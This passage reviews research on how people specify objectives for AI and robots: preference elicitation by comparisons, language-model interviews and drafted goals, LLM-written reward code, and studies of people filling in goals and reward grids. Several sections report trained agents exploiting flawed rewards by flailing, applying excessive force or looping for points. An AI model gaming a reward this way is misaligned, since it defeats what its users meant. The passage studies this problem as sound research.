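$$w\cdot\big(x(A)-x(B)\big)\ge 0$$

which is true only on one side of a flat boundary. Each answer therefore cuts away part of the space. The algorithm invents two runs whose boundary passes near the middle of what remains, so that either answer removes a large piece.

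Shi and Knox put the number of questions needed at $n\log\kappa$, up to a constant factor, where $\kappa=nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is now the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. Doubling the precision adds only about $n$ questions, because the number grows with the logarithm of $\kappa$. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that no method can do fundamentally better with comparisons of this sort.

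But Zilberstein and colleagues dispute that the common version of this method, which Shi and Knox recommend for most cases, has any such limit on the number of questions. The two groups seem to disagree because they measure precision differently. Shi and Knox rely on how much volume each answer removes, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues measure the greatest distance across the region that remains. A region can lose nearly all its volume and still be long and thin, leaving some weights almost undetermined. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore use cuts for the first 30 questions, then switch to a slower method with a guaranteed limit. With six features, 26 people needed about 40 questions on average, and one needed 74. The average excludes people who gave up, typically after about eight questions.

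The efficiency depends on having the right features. If Ana always chooses the smoother ride and the algorithm measures only time and cost, it will attribute her choices to time and cost.

### Finding a traveler's price per minute

With two features, time and money, the only unknown is their ratio, the number of dollars a traveler would pay to save one minute. Suppose it lies between 0 and 1.60. The algorithm asks whether the traveler would pay an extra 8 dollars to arrive ten minutes earlier. A yes means the ratio is at least 0.80 and a no means it is at most that, so either answer halves the range. Five answers narrow the range to a width of $1.60/2^5=0.05$. A traveler whose true value is 0.52 would answer no to 8 dollars, yes to 4, no to 6, yes to 5 and no to 5.50, leaving a range of 0.50 to 0.55.

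Now suppose the true value is 0.90, and the traveler gets the first answer wrong, perhaps by misreading the fare.

| Extra fare for ten minutes saved | Answer | Range left (dollars per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | No (wrong) | 0 to 0.80 |
| $4.00 | Yes | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| $6.00 | Yes | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| $7.00 | Yes | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| $7.50 | Yes | 0.75 to 0.80 |

The last four answers are truthful, but the final range excludes the true value and is as narrow as before. A traveler whose true value was 0.77 would have given the same five answers, so no analysis of them could reveal the mistake.

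Shi and Knox's method never asks the same question twice, and its constraints never conflict, because of how the algorithm chooses questions. Each question's boundary passes through the region of weights that remains, so some weights are left whatever the person answers. Even random answers would produce a conflict-free range. Shi and Knox count both properties as advantages, but the consistency is not evidence that the weights are accurate, and they report no experiment that could provide such evidence.

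To catch the error, the algorithm has to ask a question that the earlier answers already settle. If it offers the same ten minutes for $8.50 and the traveler accepts, the answers conflict. If the earlier answers were right, though, the extra question doesn't narrow the estimate. Zilberstein and colleagues ran a similar check by asking each participant ten random questions at the end. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% after excluding answers of "too close to call". When the researchers also stopped counting misses on near-ties as errors, the second figure rose to 93.6%. So the weights were mostly right about clear differences, but they still mispredicted about one in five of the answers that stated a preference.

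### Methods that allow for wrong answers

As halving shrinks the range around the true value, the algorithm's questions get harder because the two options become nearly equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make the most mistakes on such choices. With $\beta=1$ per dollar, a traveler who values ten minutes at 9 dollars has a 27% chance of refusing to pay 8 dollars, but less than a 1% chance of refusing to pay 4.

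Basu and colleagues' algorithm uses this by making each possible set of weights more or less probable after every answer, without discarding any. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes the same idea for searches in general. Applied to the traveler's five answers, with $\beta=1$ and all values equally likely at the start, this method gives 0.84 as the most probable value, with a 69% chance that the true value is above 0.80 and only a 13% chance that it lies between 0.75 and 0.80. The mistaken answer distorts the result less because it was a close call, and the four truthful answers all favor higher values. But the result depends on $\beta$. An algorithm that assumed $\beta=10$ would put over 70% of the probability back into the wrong range.

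A simpler remedy is to give each answer a margin. If the traveler can misjudge an offer by up to 1.50 dollars, a refusal at 8 dollars rules out only values above 0.95. The five answers then leave a range of 0.60 to 0.95, which is wide but contains the true value. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) similarly allows a set amount of inconsistency, and lets people say they are indifferent.

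The algorithm could also repeat every question and take the majority answer. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives a formula for a number of repeats that is always enough. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the formula gives 15 repeats for each of five questions (75 answers) for a 95% chance that every majority is right. The formula is cautious, and a direct calculation shows that 5 repeats each (25 answers) would be enough. Both figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a traveler who mistakes the extra fare for the total fare will give the same wrong answer every time.

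All these remedies require more questions or reduce precision. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, a method that needed about as few questions as any other when answers were perfect lost the most accuracy when answers were imperfect. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found, also in simulation, that carefully chosen questions beat random ones when people made slips in answering, but had little or no advantage when people's weights varied from one question to the next.

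Basu and colleagues also asked people which feature was most responsible for their choice, so that each comparison would provide more information. In a small pilot, people's comparisons became more reliable, with $\beta$ rising from 1.6 to 5.65. The added question may not explain the whole improvement, because the algorithm also chose pairs of runs that differed in fewer features and were probably easier to compare. In a later laboratory study, participants preferred the driving style learned with the extra question to the one learned from comparisons alone. The extra question is a limited form of direct entry, since the person tells the algorithm which feature mattered.

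## The case for having a language model draft the objective

Comparisons can only set weights for the features on a list, and a checklist can only collect facts that its designer thought of. A request written as a sentence has neither limit. Ana can type her one-sentence request, and a language model can ask whether the suitcase needs to stay upright, which she didn't mention. She says yes, because it has a laptop in it. The model ticks the two facts, shows her the goal and lets her change it. She has done no arithmetic, and unlike someone who ranks videos, she ends up with a specification she can read.

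The best argument for having a language model draft the objective is that people recognize more of their objectives than they can list. Business students in a study by Bond and colleagues, for example, recognized objectives on a master list that they had not listed themselves. That list covered a single decision, but a language model can produce one for almost any task in seconds.

People also seem to want this kind of help. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write the brief for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI exhaustive instructions because they didn't trust it to work out what they meant. They said they would prefer a system that questioned the brief before starting and pushed back on unclear parts. The participants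 never ran their briefs, so the study is evidence that people want such a system, but not that it would work.

Whether having a language model draft the objective works depends on how accurately the person describes what they want, how accurately the model turns that description into a specification, and whether the person notices errors in either step.

### Interviewing the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) named the basic idea generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In the study, GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they like, when (if ever) it is right to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants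 wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used the transcript or paragraph to predict each person's answers to new cases.

The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every subject, though not significantly for the stolen bread. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. With 20 to 30 of the 388 participants in each condition, this is a modest advantage over a fairly weak baseline, a paragraph that participants had no chance to revise.

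A written paragraph can fail to capture what a person will accept. One participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu. Like Ana's sentence, the rule seemed complete until a counterexample turned up. An interviewer that invents test cases might produce the counterexample early.

But GPT-4 predicted directly from the interview transcript and did not write a goal or reward function, so participants had no draft to inspect. Some later systems add a draft. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a model receives example scenes from household robot tasks with the possible actions in each, but not the user's choices. It questions the user until it judges that it has enough information or reaches the message limit, and then writes rules. *GUIDE* (2026) combines several types of question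 with a running estimate of what the user values, and lets experts inspect and steer the process.

*TO-GATE* (2025) trains the interviewer, penalizing ineffective questions, but GPT-4 played the users in its conversations. This is a serious limitation because Li and colleagues found that simulated users matched real people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

A model can ask questions and still use the answers badly. *Is That Clear?* (2026) deliberately creates this problem in an experiment. An assistant asks about two of the three parts of a decision, and some of its advice then follows the user's stated preference but breaks a hard constraint. A user who checked only that the advice reflected their answers would miss the violation. Some wishes are also too vague to specify, however faithfully a model records them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) therefore begins by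 assessing whether a description is specific enough to act on.

### Guessing the objective from work in progress

An interview takes time, and some people don't know what to ask for. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, Poppins, that infers objectives without asking questions. It takes a screenshot of whatever the user is working on, and a model drafts several possible objectives from it. Each has a short name, a description of a sentence or two, and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance. The user can choose a different objective, or edit, add or delete one. Poppins then uses the chosen objective to generate help and to score the results.

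For example, one participant submitted a screenshot of a draft handbook for teaching assistants, with an unresolved comment asking for a clearer description of their role. Given only the screenshot, a model suggested a tool for comparing courses. Given the inferred objective, "Enhance TA role description", it suggested a tool for expanding the list of duties with concrete examples, which the participant found much more useful.

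In an online study, 205 people submitted 410 screenshots. They rated 76.6% of the top-weighted objectives accurate or very accurate, and preferred help based on inferred objectives in 66% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the type of help. When asked for their most important goal, they could pick one of the three top-weighted objectives, shown in random order, or type their own, and they typed their own 2.2% of the time.

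However, users picked the system's top-weighted objective only 42.9% of the time, while random picks among the three would give 33%. So a guess can accurately describe one of the user's goals without being what they most want done. If the screen had shown only the top guess with a button to accept it, most people would have seen an objective that was not their first choice, and many would probably have called it accurate.

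These objectives are also sentences that guide a language model, so a robot that learns from rewards needs them translated into a formal specification.

### Turning a description into reward code

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the standard method as a loop. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several reward functions in Python. A robot trains on each one. The software keeps the best and returns the results to the model, which then writes improved versions. In one system, Text2Reward, a person can watch videos of the robot and type comments for the next revision.

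*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of this method in long tasks. In one simulation, a robot carries apples and eggs to a sink and must keep away from a stool on its way to pick up or drop off an egg. When a model wrote an ordinary reward function, the function applied the penalty only at the moment of picking up or putting down, so the robot had no reason to avoid the stool along the way. A user who skimmed the code would have seen a penalty for being near the stool and might well have approved the function.

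Their remedy is to have the model write two reward functions. One scores the robot's choice of subtask, given the subtask before it, and the other scores how the robot carries out the current subtask. Rewards can therefore depend on some of what the robot has already done, which an ordinary reward table doesn't allow, as the example of the corridor with two pillars showed. For example, a user can ask a rescue robot to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next.

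In the rescue task, 69% of the two-level designs led to behavior that fully matched the description, compared with 12.5% of ordinary ones. In a kitchen task with a set chopping order, the figures were 93% and 10%. These percentages exclude reward functions that kept the robot from finishing its task. An ordinary reward function could have expressed the chopping order, but only one did. The two-level format extends what the code can express, and it also seems to help the model write correct code.

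Qian and colleagues also had 30 untrained people watch videos and rate from 1 to 5 how well the robot followed the written description. For delivering one type at a time, the two-level designs scored 4.76 and the other design scored 2.42. For chopping in order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. The two designs scored about equally on avoiding hazards while carrying supplies. This is good evidence that a model can translate a precise description faithfully, but the researchers supplied the descriptions, and nobody in the study had to put their own wish into words or correct the code.

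### When a longer description doesn't help

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested the natural advice for improving a bad draft, which is to describe the objective in more detail. Their targets were six known reward functions, two for each of three simulated problems: setting COVID-19 lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. They asked Gemini 3 to write a reward function for each target, giving it either no description of the objective, a realistic one of the kind a careful person might write, or a highly detailed one written by a model that had seen the target's code.

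To score the results, they ranked 500 simulated runs by the target and by the new reward function and measured how well the two orders agreed. Leaving ties aside, their measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{\text{pairs of runs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and −1 is a complete reversal. A score of 0.27 means that the two agree on about 64% of pairs, and 0.85 means about 93%.

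For the insulin target that emphasizes health, the scores were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each score is an average of three attempts, with a standard error of 0.17 or more, so the scores are indistinguishable. Descriptions did help with simpler targets. When the target was just the average speed of traffic, the score rose from 0.67 with no description to 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one.

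A likely reason is that the detailed insulin description weighted one unit of squared "glucose risk" the same as one unit of insulin but didn't give the formula for glucose risk. At a blood glucose reading of 250, the target's formula gives a squared risk of about 1.8. A model that squared the distance from a healthy level of 140 would get 12,100, and with the same weights, the penalty for using insulin would be negligible by comparison. The detailed pandemic description also gave precise weights, but it penalized tightening the rules when infections are "very low" without giving the threshold, which the target sets at 0.5% of the population.

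### Drafting features, then asking about imagined runs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that separates features from weights. It is "experience-free" because it learns the reward function without running the robot or the simulator, which matters when trying out bad behavior would be slow or would harm a patient.

EARS starts with a dialogue between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. Following a fixed sequence of prompts, they list objectives that people might have and discard any they can't measure with the available data. For each remaining objective, they write a short Python function that computes a feature, such as the share of the population in critical condition. They also estimate the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a whole run.

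The software then makes up runs by picking a random total for each feature within its range, and has the user pick the better of two. It chooses the pairs whose answers would do the most to narrow down the remaining candidate weights. The two runs differ in at most two features, because the researchers suspect that such pairs are easier to judge. Ana might have to choose between a suitcase that arrives upright in 40 seconds and one that arrives on its side in 15, with the same battery use. An algorithm finds weights that fit the answers, much as it would for videos of real runs.

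In the most practical version, a language model reads the written description and answers the comparisons. It attempts each one three times and takes the majority answer. The table compares this method with having the model write the reward function directly from the same description.

| Target | Direct, realistic description | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
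| Insulin: low health risk, little insulin | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost, no deaths | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the model produced a poor reward function when it wrote code from the user's words but a good one when it used the same words to answer concrete questions. Rani and colleagues doubt that a user's words contain enough information for a specification, but in this case they did, at least when combined with what the model already knew about diabetes.

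But EARS failed on the traffic target that combines speed with safe distances. On the sixth target, which adds the penalty for tightening pandemic rules when infections are low, it scored only 0.32 with the detailed description. It scored 0.73 on that target when a formula answered the comparisons instead of the model, which suggests that the drafted features were adequate and the model's answers caused the low score.

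The formula's scores are probably too high, because the researchers fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 runs they used for the test. Even so, the drafted features clearly helped. With the formula supplying the answers, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin targets, but only 0.44 and 0.07 when the imagined runs used the simulator's raw measurements as features.

The formula, rather than a person, generated the answers to these comparisons, either 2,000 noisy ones or 1,000 perfect ones. At ten seconds each, 2,000 answers would take Ana more than five and a half hours, and some of Zilberstein and colleagues' participants gave up after far fewer. Many of the imagined runs are also physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge them sensibly. So the study supports drafting features and asking about concrete cases, but it doesn't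 test whether human answers would produce the same scores.

### High scores for strange behavior

A reward function can match a known target formula and still not match a person's judgment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this on robots trained with reward functions that language models wrote. Two of its authors watched 257 clips and rated whether the robot had completed the task. For most clips, they also rated whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

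The largest gap was with simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained robots, 9 earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but they flailed along, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. In another task, a robot arm scored well on scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The language model was only part of the problem, because the benchmark's reward was itself a poor specification of walking. Two simple programs that the researchers wrote by hand earned similar rewards by hopping backward or rocking in place. The task descriptions had the same flaw, since they mostly covered what to achieve and left out how. A language model that searches hard for a high score will exploit that omission unless someone corrects it.

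Only two people, both authors, rated the clips, and on the clips they both rated, their scores correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids were the lowest possible, so it is very unlikely that a larger panel would have found the flailing natural.

### Whether people correct the draft

Defenders of drafting can reply that a draft is only a proposal, so if the model leaves out "upright", Ana can put it back. This reply holds if she reads the draft, understands it, notices the omission and bothers to fix it.

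The evidence on the last step is discouraging. Lam and colleagues watched 17 people use Poppins on their own writing. The participants were quick to confirm an inferred goal unless it was noticeably wrong. Some said they wanted to change a tool, or hovered over the control, but then left it alone. This may be partly because editing took several clicks and a new tool could take minutes. Yet 71% to 77% of them reported sufficient control, compared with 53% for an ordinary chat tool, so the option to edit evidently gave people a sense of control even when they didn't use it. Schroder and colleagues' editable robot plans likewise increased people's sense of control without significantly improving results.

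People may have many corrections that they never volunteer. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people screens that a model had generated for tasks such as planning an event, and asked what they would keep or change. The participants came up with 332 changes. Several said a polished look had kept them from thinking of changes, and one said plain boxes would have felt easier to alter. The study didn't count how many changes people would have requested without prompting, and it concerned screens, not reward functions. But it suggests that an interface should ask "what would you change here?" about particular parts of a draft instead of offering a general option to edit.

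It may also help to show what the draft would make the system do. Petridis and colleagues recommend rough drafts and complete test runs before long projects. Ana can't be expected to find a misplaced stool penalty in Python, but she could see a robot brush past the stool. Watching has limits too, because video doesn't show force. In the tasks with simulated patients, the two human raters scored completion at 0.45 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 on the benchmark, partly because they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. On clips with high benchmark scores, the ratings from a model used as a judge were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

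None of these studies measured how many people catch a mistake planted in a drafted objective. The experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give people Ana's request and a draft goal that is missing "the suitcase is upright", then count how many add it back.

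## Can people without training enter correct goals and rewards?

People need to know what a correct entry looks like, whether they fill in a form themselves or check one that a language model has drafted. Rani and colleagues tested whether people without AI expertise know this. They expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards, as other researchers often assume. But in their main study, people got only 18% of the goals right, compared with 47% of the score grids. In two follow-up studies, people did about as well on goals as on grids, which raises the question of why they did so much worse on goals in the main study.

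### Four small studies

The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research, and built three simple tasks. The tasks involve a robot that carries a suitcase around a workspace, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up and drops off a passenger and has to keep its battery charged.

In the main study, 15 people did all three tasks with both forms, which produced 45 goals and 45 grids. For each form, they first watched a training video in which a robot did something simple while the screen showed the matching goal or grid. They then watched a new run and filled in the form so that a robot would behave the same way. The screens avoided technical terms and called the two forms "facts" and "scores". Five participants had already taken an AI course, and three rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert.

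After seeing how many goals were wrong, Rani and colleagues tried two variations. In the first, five people did the same three tasks with new videos, in which animations showed facts becoming false as the robot acted. In the second, another 15 people did only the suitcase task, with a shorter score form that left out the actions. They gave each fact one score, and a situation's score was the sum of the scores of its true facts.

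Another 15 people did the reverse task, in which they saw a correct goal or grid and chose which of three videos matched it.

| Study | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
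| Picking the matching video | 15 | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

### Facts that were true only midway

The most common mistake people made with goals was ticking a fact that was true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". Rani and colleagues observe that these goals read like descriptions of a procedure. The mistake is understandable, because the form asked for "facts to be achieved" and the robot did achieve a grip on the suitcase. A checklist cannot record that the robot held the suitcase before delivering it.

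According to the paper's text, about 75% of the wrong goals included facts that didn't belong, but the results table labels the wrong goals as incomplete. The text is more believable, because success rose from 18% to 73% with the new videos, which animated facts becoming false. That animation would help someone who had ticked too many facts.

The same misunderstanding does much less damage in a grid than on a checklist. Suppose Ana thinks the robot deserves credit for carrying her suitcase, and enters 10 points for moving while holding it. If "move" only takes the robot from the door to the desk, her intended run now scores 81.9 instead of 72.9 and is still the best. If she instead ticks "the robot is holding the suitcase" on the checklist, the robot has no plan. So the main study partly measured how well each form tolerates one particular mistake.

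In the procedure that Rani and colleagues describe, participants also never see what their entries would make a robot do, so nobody who ticked an impossible combination found out. A working tool would have immediately shown an error message for many of the 37 wrong goals. The 18% success rate is for first attempts without feedback, and is probably a poor guide to how well people would do after a minute of correcting their entries.

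Rani and colleagues also predicted that people would specify too little, but found that they more often specified too much. Of the correct entries in the main study, 6 of 8 goals and 16 of 21 grids were overspecified, as were all the correct entries in both follow-ups.

One reason people overspecify is probably that the form lists every fact. Someone who has just watched the robot finish can tick whatever is true, including "the robot is by the desk". To leave it out, they would have to realize that it follows from the other facts. The standard is also strict for grids, because one unnecessary number among about thirty cells makes a grid overspecified.

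This doesn't mean that people rarely forget things, because, as Rani and colleagues point out, their scenarios were simple enough for participants to go through all the possible facts. When Bond and colleagues' business students had to list their own objectives, most missed at least one of their most important ones. Designers can forget things too. If a designer leaves "the suitcase is upright" off the form, Ana can fill in every relevant box and the robot can still drop her laptop. Rani and colleagues' study had no way to record that kind of omission.

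### Preferred, but not more accurate

Participants preferred goals to grids. In the main study, 13 of 15 found goals easier to specify and 11 of 15 found them more intuitive. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand of specifying a goal at 9.4 and a grid at 12.7. Specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, and a grid took 149. One person in an early trial of the interface said of the rewards, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this."

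People's sense of how well they had done was a poor guide to accuracy. They rated their own performance at 14.2 out of 20 with goals and 10.2 with grids, yet more than four in five of their goals were wrong. (This assumes that a high rating meant they thought they had done well, which fits their other answers.) The ratings showed a similar gap in the study with the new videos, even though the two forms were about equally accurate there. This is worrying for direct entry because someone who feels confident about a wrong goal has little reason to check it.

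People were much better at reading specifications than at writing them. They picked the right video for 93% of goals and 91% of grids, while guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Reading a grid didn't take significantly longer than reading a goal or feel significantly more mentally demanding, but most people said goals were easier.

This is encouraging for anyone who would have a language model write the first draft, but the researchers had written these specifications themselves. If they followed their own recipe for converting goals, which puts the same number in the exit column for each goal fact, a reader could ignore the zeros and treat the grid as a checklist. The grids that participants wrote usually had extra numbers. Nobody had to find a mistake in a cluttered grid or work out the combined effect of several conflicting scores.

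### Whether grids really did as well

The researchers compared each goal with a list of the right facts, but marked each grid by calculating what the robot would do. A grid passed if the intended run was among the best, even if other runs tied with it. Four grids passed in this way, whereas an incomplete goal always failed.

If the stricter rule had applied to both forms, 38% of grids would have passed, compared with 18% of goals. The more lenient rule is harder to apply after the fact, but only about a quarter of the wrong goals contained no false facts, so at most about nine could have been correct but incomplete. Counting all nine as correct would raise the pass rate for goals to 38%, compared with 47% for grids. The uneven marking therefore exaggerates the grids' lead in the main study but probably doesn't account for all of it.

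The later results are too imprecise to show that the two forms are equal. With five people, the difference between 73% and 67% is a single entry, and one confused person could have produced three of the four wrong goals. In the suitcase-only study, 10 correct answers out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate of about 42% to 85%. The studies could easily have missed a real advantage of 15 or 20 percentage points for either form.

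In the suitcase-only study, which removed the actions, success with rewards rose from 47% to 67% and success with goals rose from 18% to 67%. Rani and colleagues also conclude from this study that the actions had been helping people write rewards, because rewards lost their lead over goals without them. But success with rewards didn't fall, and the checklist for goals had no actions to remove, so something else must have made the study easier. The obvious candidate is the suitcase task itself, but readers can't check this because the published tables combine the main study's three tasks.

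The most important limitation is that the robots could not get stuck in loops. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this, and it removes the main danger of giving points for intermediate steps. Ana's 10 points for moving with the suitcase are harmless only if the robot can't go back. If it can, and there is no time limit, it can carry the suitcase to and fro forever. With $x$ points per move and a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

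$$x(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=9x$$

while delivering the suitcase is worth $72.9+0.9x$. The two are equal at $x=9$. With 8 points Ana gets her suitcase, and with 10 she doesn't. So some of the grids that passed in this study might well fail in a room where the robot could turn round.

### What experts did when loops were possible

Booth and colleagues had already found in 2023 that experts make this kind of mistake. In a survey of 24 people with experience in reinforcement learning, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts, mostly graduate students, spend an hour designing a reward function for the Hungry-Thirsty task by filling in its table of four numbers.

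Of the 30 final tables, 25 were correct when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 (47%) were still correct when they were in opposite corners. The percentage for the untrained people's grids was the same, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that experts are no better than beginners. The experts' tables had to work in 12 layouts with random thirst, while each grid in the other study had to reproduce one run in a predictable world.

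The experts could have avoided the problem by entering the plain table, which rewards only steps without hunger. Any of the available algorithms could learn from that table, yet 97% of the experts added something to help the agent learn. They had an incentive to do so, because the ten whose agents performed best over the whole of training earned a $10 bonus, and a table that speeds up learning could improve their agents' performance. The experts were using the table both to state the objective and to guide the agent's learning. An interface for ordinary users could ask only for the objective and leave the guidance to specialists or software.

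About 83% of the experts chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Knowing this did not always prevent mistakes. Expert B explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, and added that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty would make things worse. But Expert B's own reward table keeps the agent at the water when the food is far away.

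Being able to train agents and look at the results did not reliably fix such mistakes either. Food and water moved to new corners each time an expert trained a new agent, so a faulty table could look fine if the easy layouts happened to come up. Of 22 experts who tried several tables and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a table that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them abandoned a table that earned about 138,000 steps without hunger over a full course of training with one of those algorithms, and submitted one that earned about 1,000. (The experts could choose other algorithms and settings, so the abandoned table may have looked worse to them than it did in this test.)

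A preview therefore helps most if it shows the situations where a specification is likely to fail. For example, if Ana sees the robot only in a room where it can't turn round, she will approve the 10 points.

### Scoring a reward function against a ranking

Experts can also check a reward function without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to score drafts from a language model. Here it compares a reward function's ranking of some runs with a person's. The full version allows for ties:

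$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ is the number in opposite orders, $X$ is the number that tie only under the reward function, and $Y$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking.

Ana's original grid, with 50 points for each goal fact, reverses the second and third runs in her ranking, so it scores $(2-1)/3=0.33$. Rani and colleagues would still mark it as correct, because they check only which run ranks first. The grid with 80 and 20 points scores 1. A blank grid is correct for any target by their formal definition, but it makes every pair tie, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

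The coefficient can also reveal that a reward function handles risk wrongly. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a self-driving car gets 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten is then worth 4 points on average, which is more than staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. If their other preferences match the reward function, five of the six pairs match and the coefficient is $(5-1)/6=0.67$. The penalty for crashing would have to exceed 90 points for the last pair to match, which few people would guess from the three original numbers.

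Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had all done research on reinforcement learning. The participants saw 12 ranked runs of Hungry-Thirsty and chose which of two reward functions better matched the ranking. With only the numbers, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time when shown the coefficient, and 95% when shown a chart of the two rankings as well. They also found the task much less demanding.

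The first figure matters more than the improvement because it suggests that many specialists can't tell which of two short reward tables is better by reading them. Ordinary users probably can't either. The improvement is less surprising, since anyone who trusted the coefficient could pick the function with the higher score. The participants also chose between ready-made functions rather than writing their own. The researchers generated the supposed domain expert's ranking from the task's true measure of success, whereas a real person's ranking would contain mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to produce the ranking.

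The coefficient also depends on which runs the person sees. Suppose Ana keeps the 80 and 20 points and adds 10 for moving with the suitcase, in a room where the robot can go both ways. Her three runs now score 81.9, 67.3 and 20, which matches her order, so the coefficient is 1. But the robot will carry the suitcase back and forth forever, because that earns 90 points, more than any of her three runs. If Ana also sees a clip of that and ranks it last, the coefficient drops to 0. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of runs, and create theirs by partly training agents on different reward functions. For Hungry-Thirsty, 12 runs gave nearly the same ordering of reward functions as 1,200.

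### Points that people mean as messages

People with no technical background also create loops, so the experts' mistakes may not be a side effect of their training. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked online volunteers to train virtual dogs. The dogs were supposed to follow a path from one corner of a small yard to the house in the opposite corner without stepping into the garden. Participants watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move from every square, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. One person's 24 responses form a complete reward table, although the person never saw them laid out as one.

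Of 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit. They typically praised the dog for each step toward the house, scolded it for entering the garden and praised it for leaving. A dog that walks up the path, cuts back through the garden and starts again gets four praises and two scoldings on each lap. Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer this mixture of praise and scolding to nothing. According to *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that wants as many rewards as possible.

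The researchers attribute this to people using rewards as messages. People praise the dog to tell it that it did the right thing, and don't expect it to walk in circles to hear the praise again. Changing the scale to purely physical rewards and punishments, or to purely verbal ones, made no noticeable difference. People do praise a dog less as it improves. After it had behaved perfectly for seven days in a row, the average reward for a lap through the garden was no longer clearly above zero. But someone filling in a score grid can't reduce the rewards later, so the grid has to be right when they submit it.

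In the final set of experiments, 540 people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some programs treated the feedback as information about which action was correct, and people could teach them the whole task. Others tried to maximize total reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. These learned to stay on the path but often never entered the house, because walking back and forth earned more reward. Ho and colleagues found little sign that people corrected this by reducing the rewards that caused it, even though they could watch it happen.

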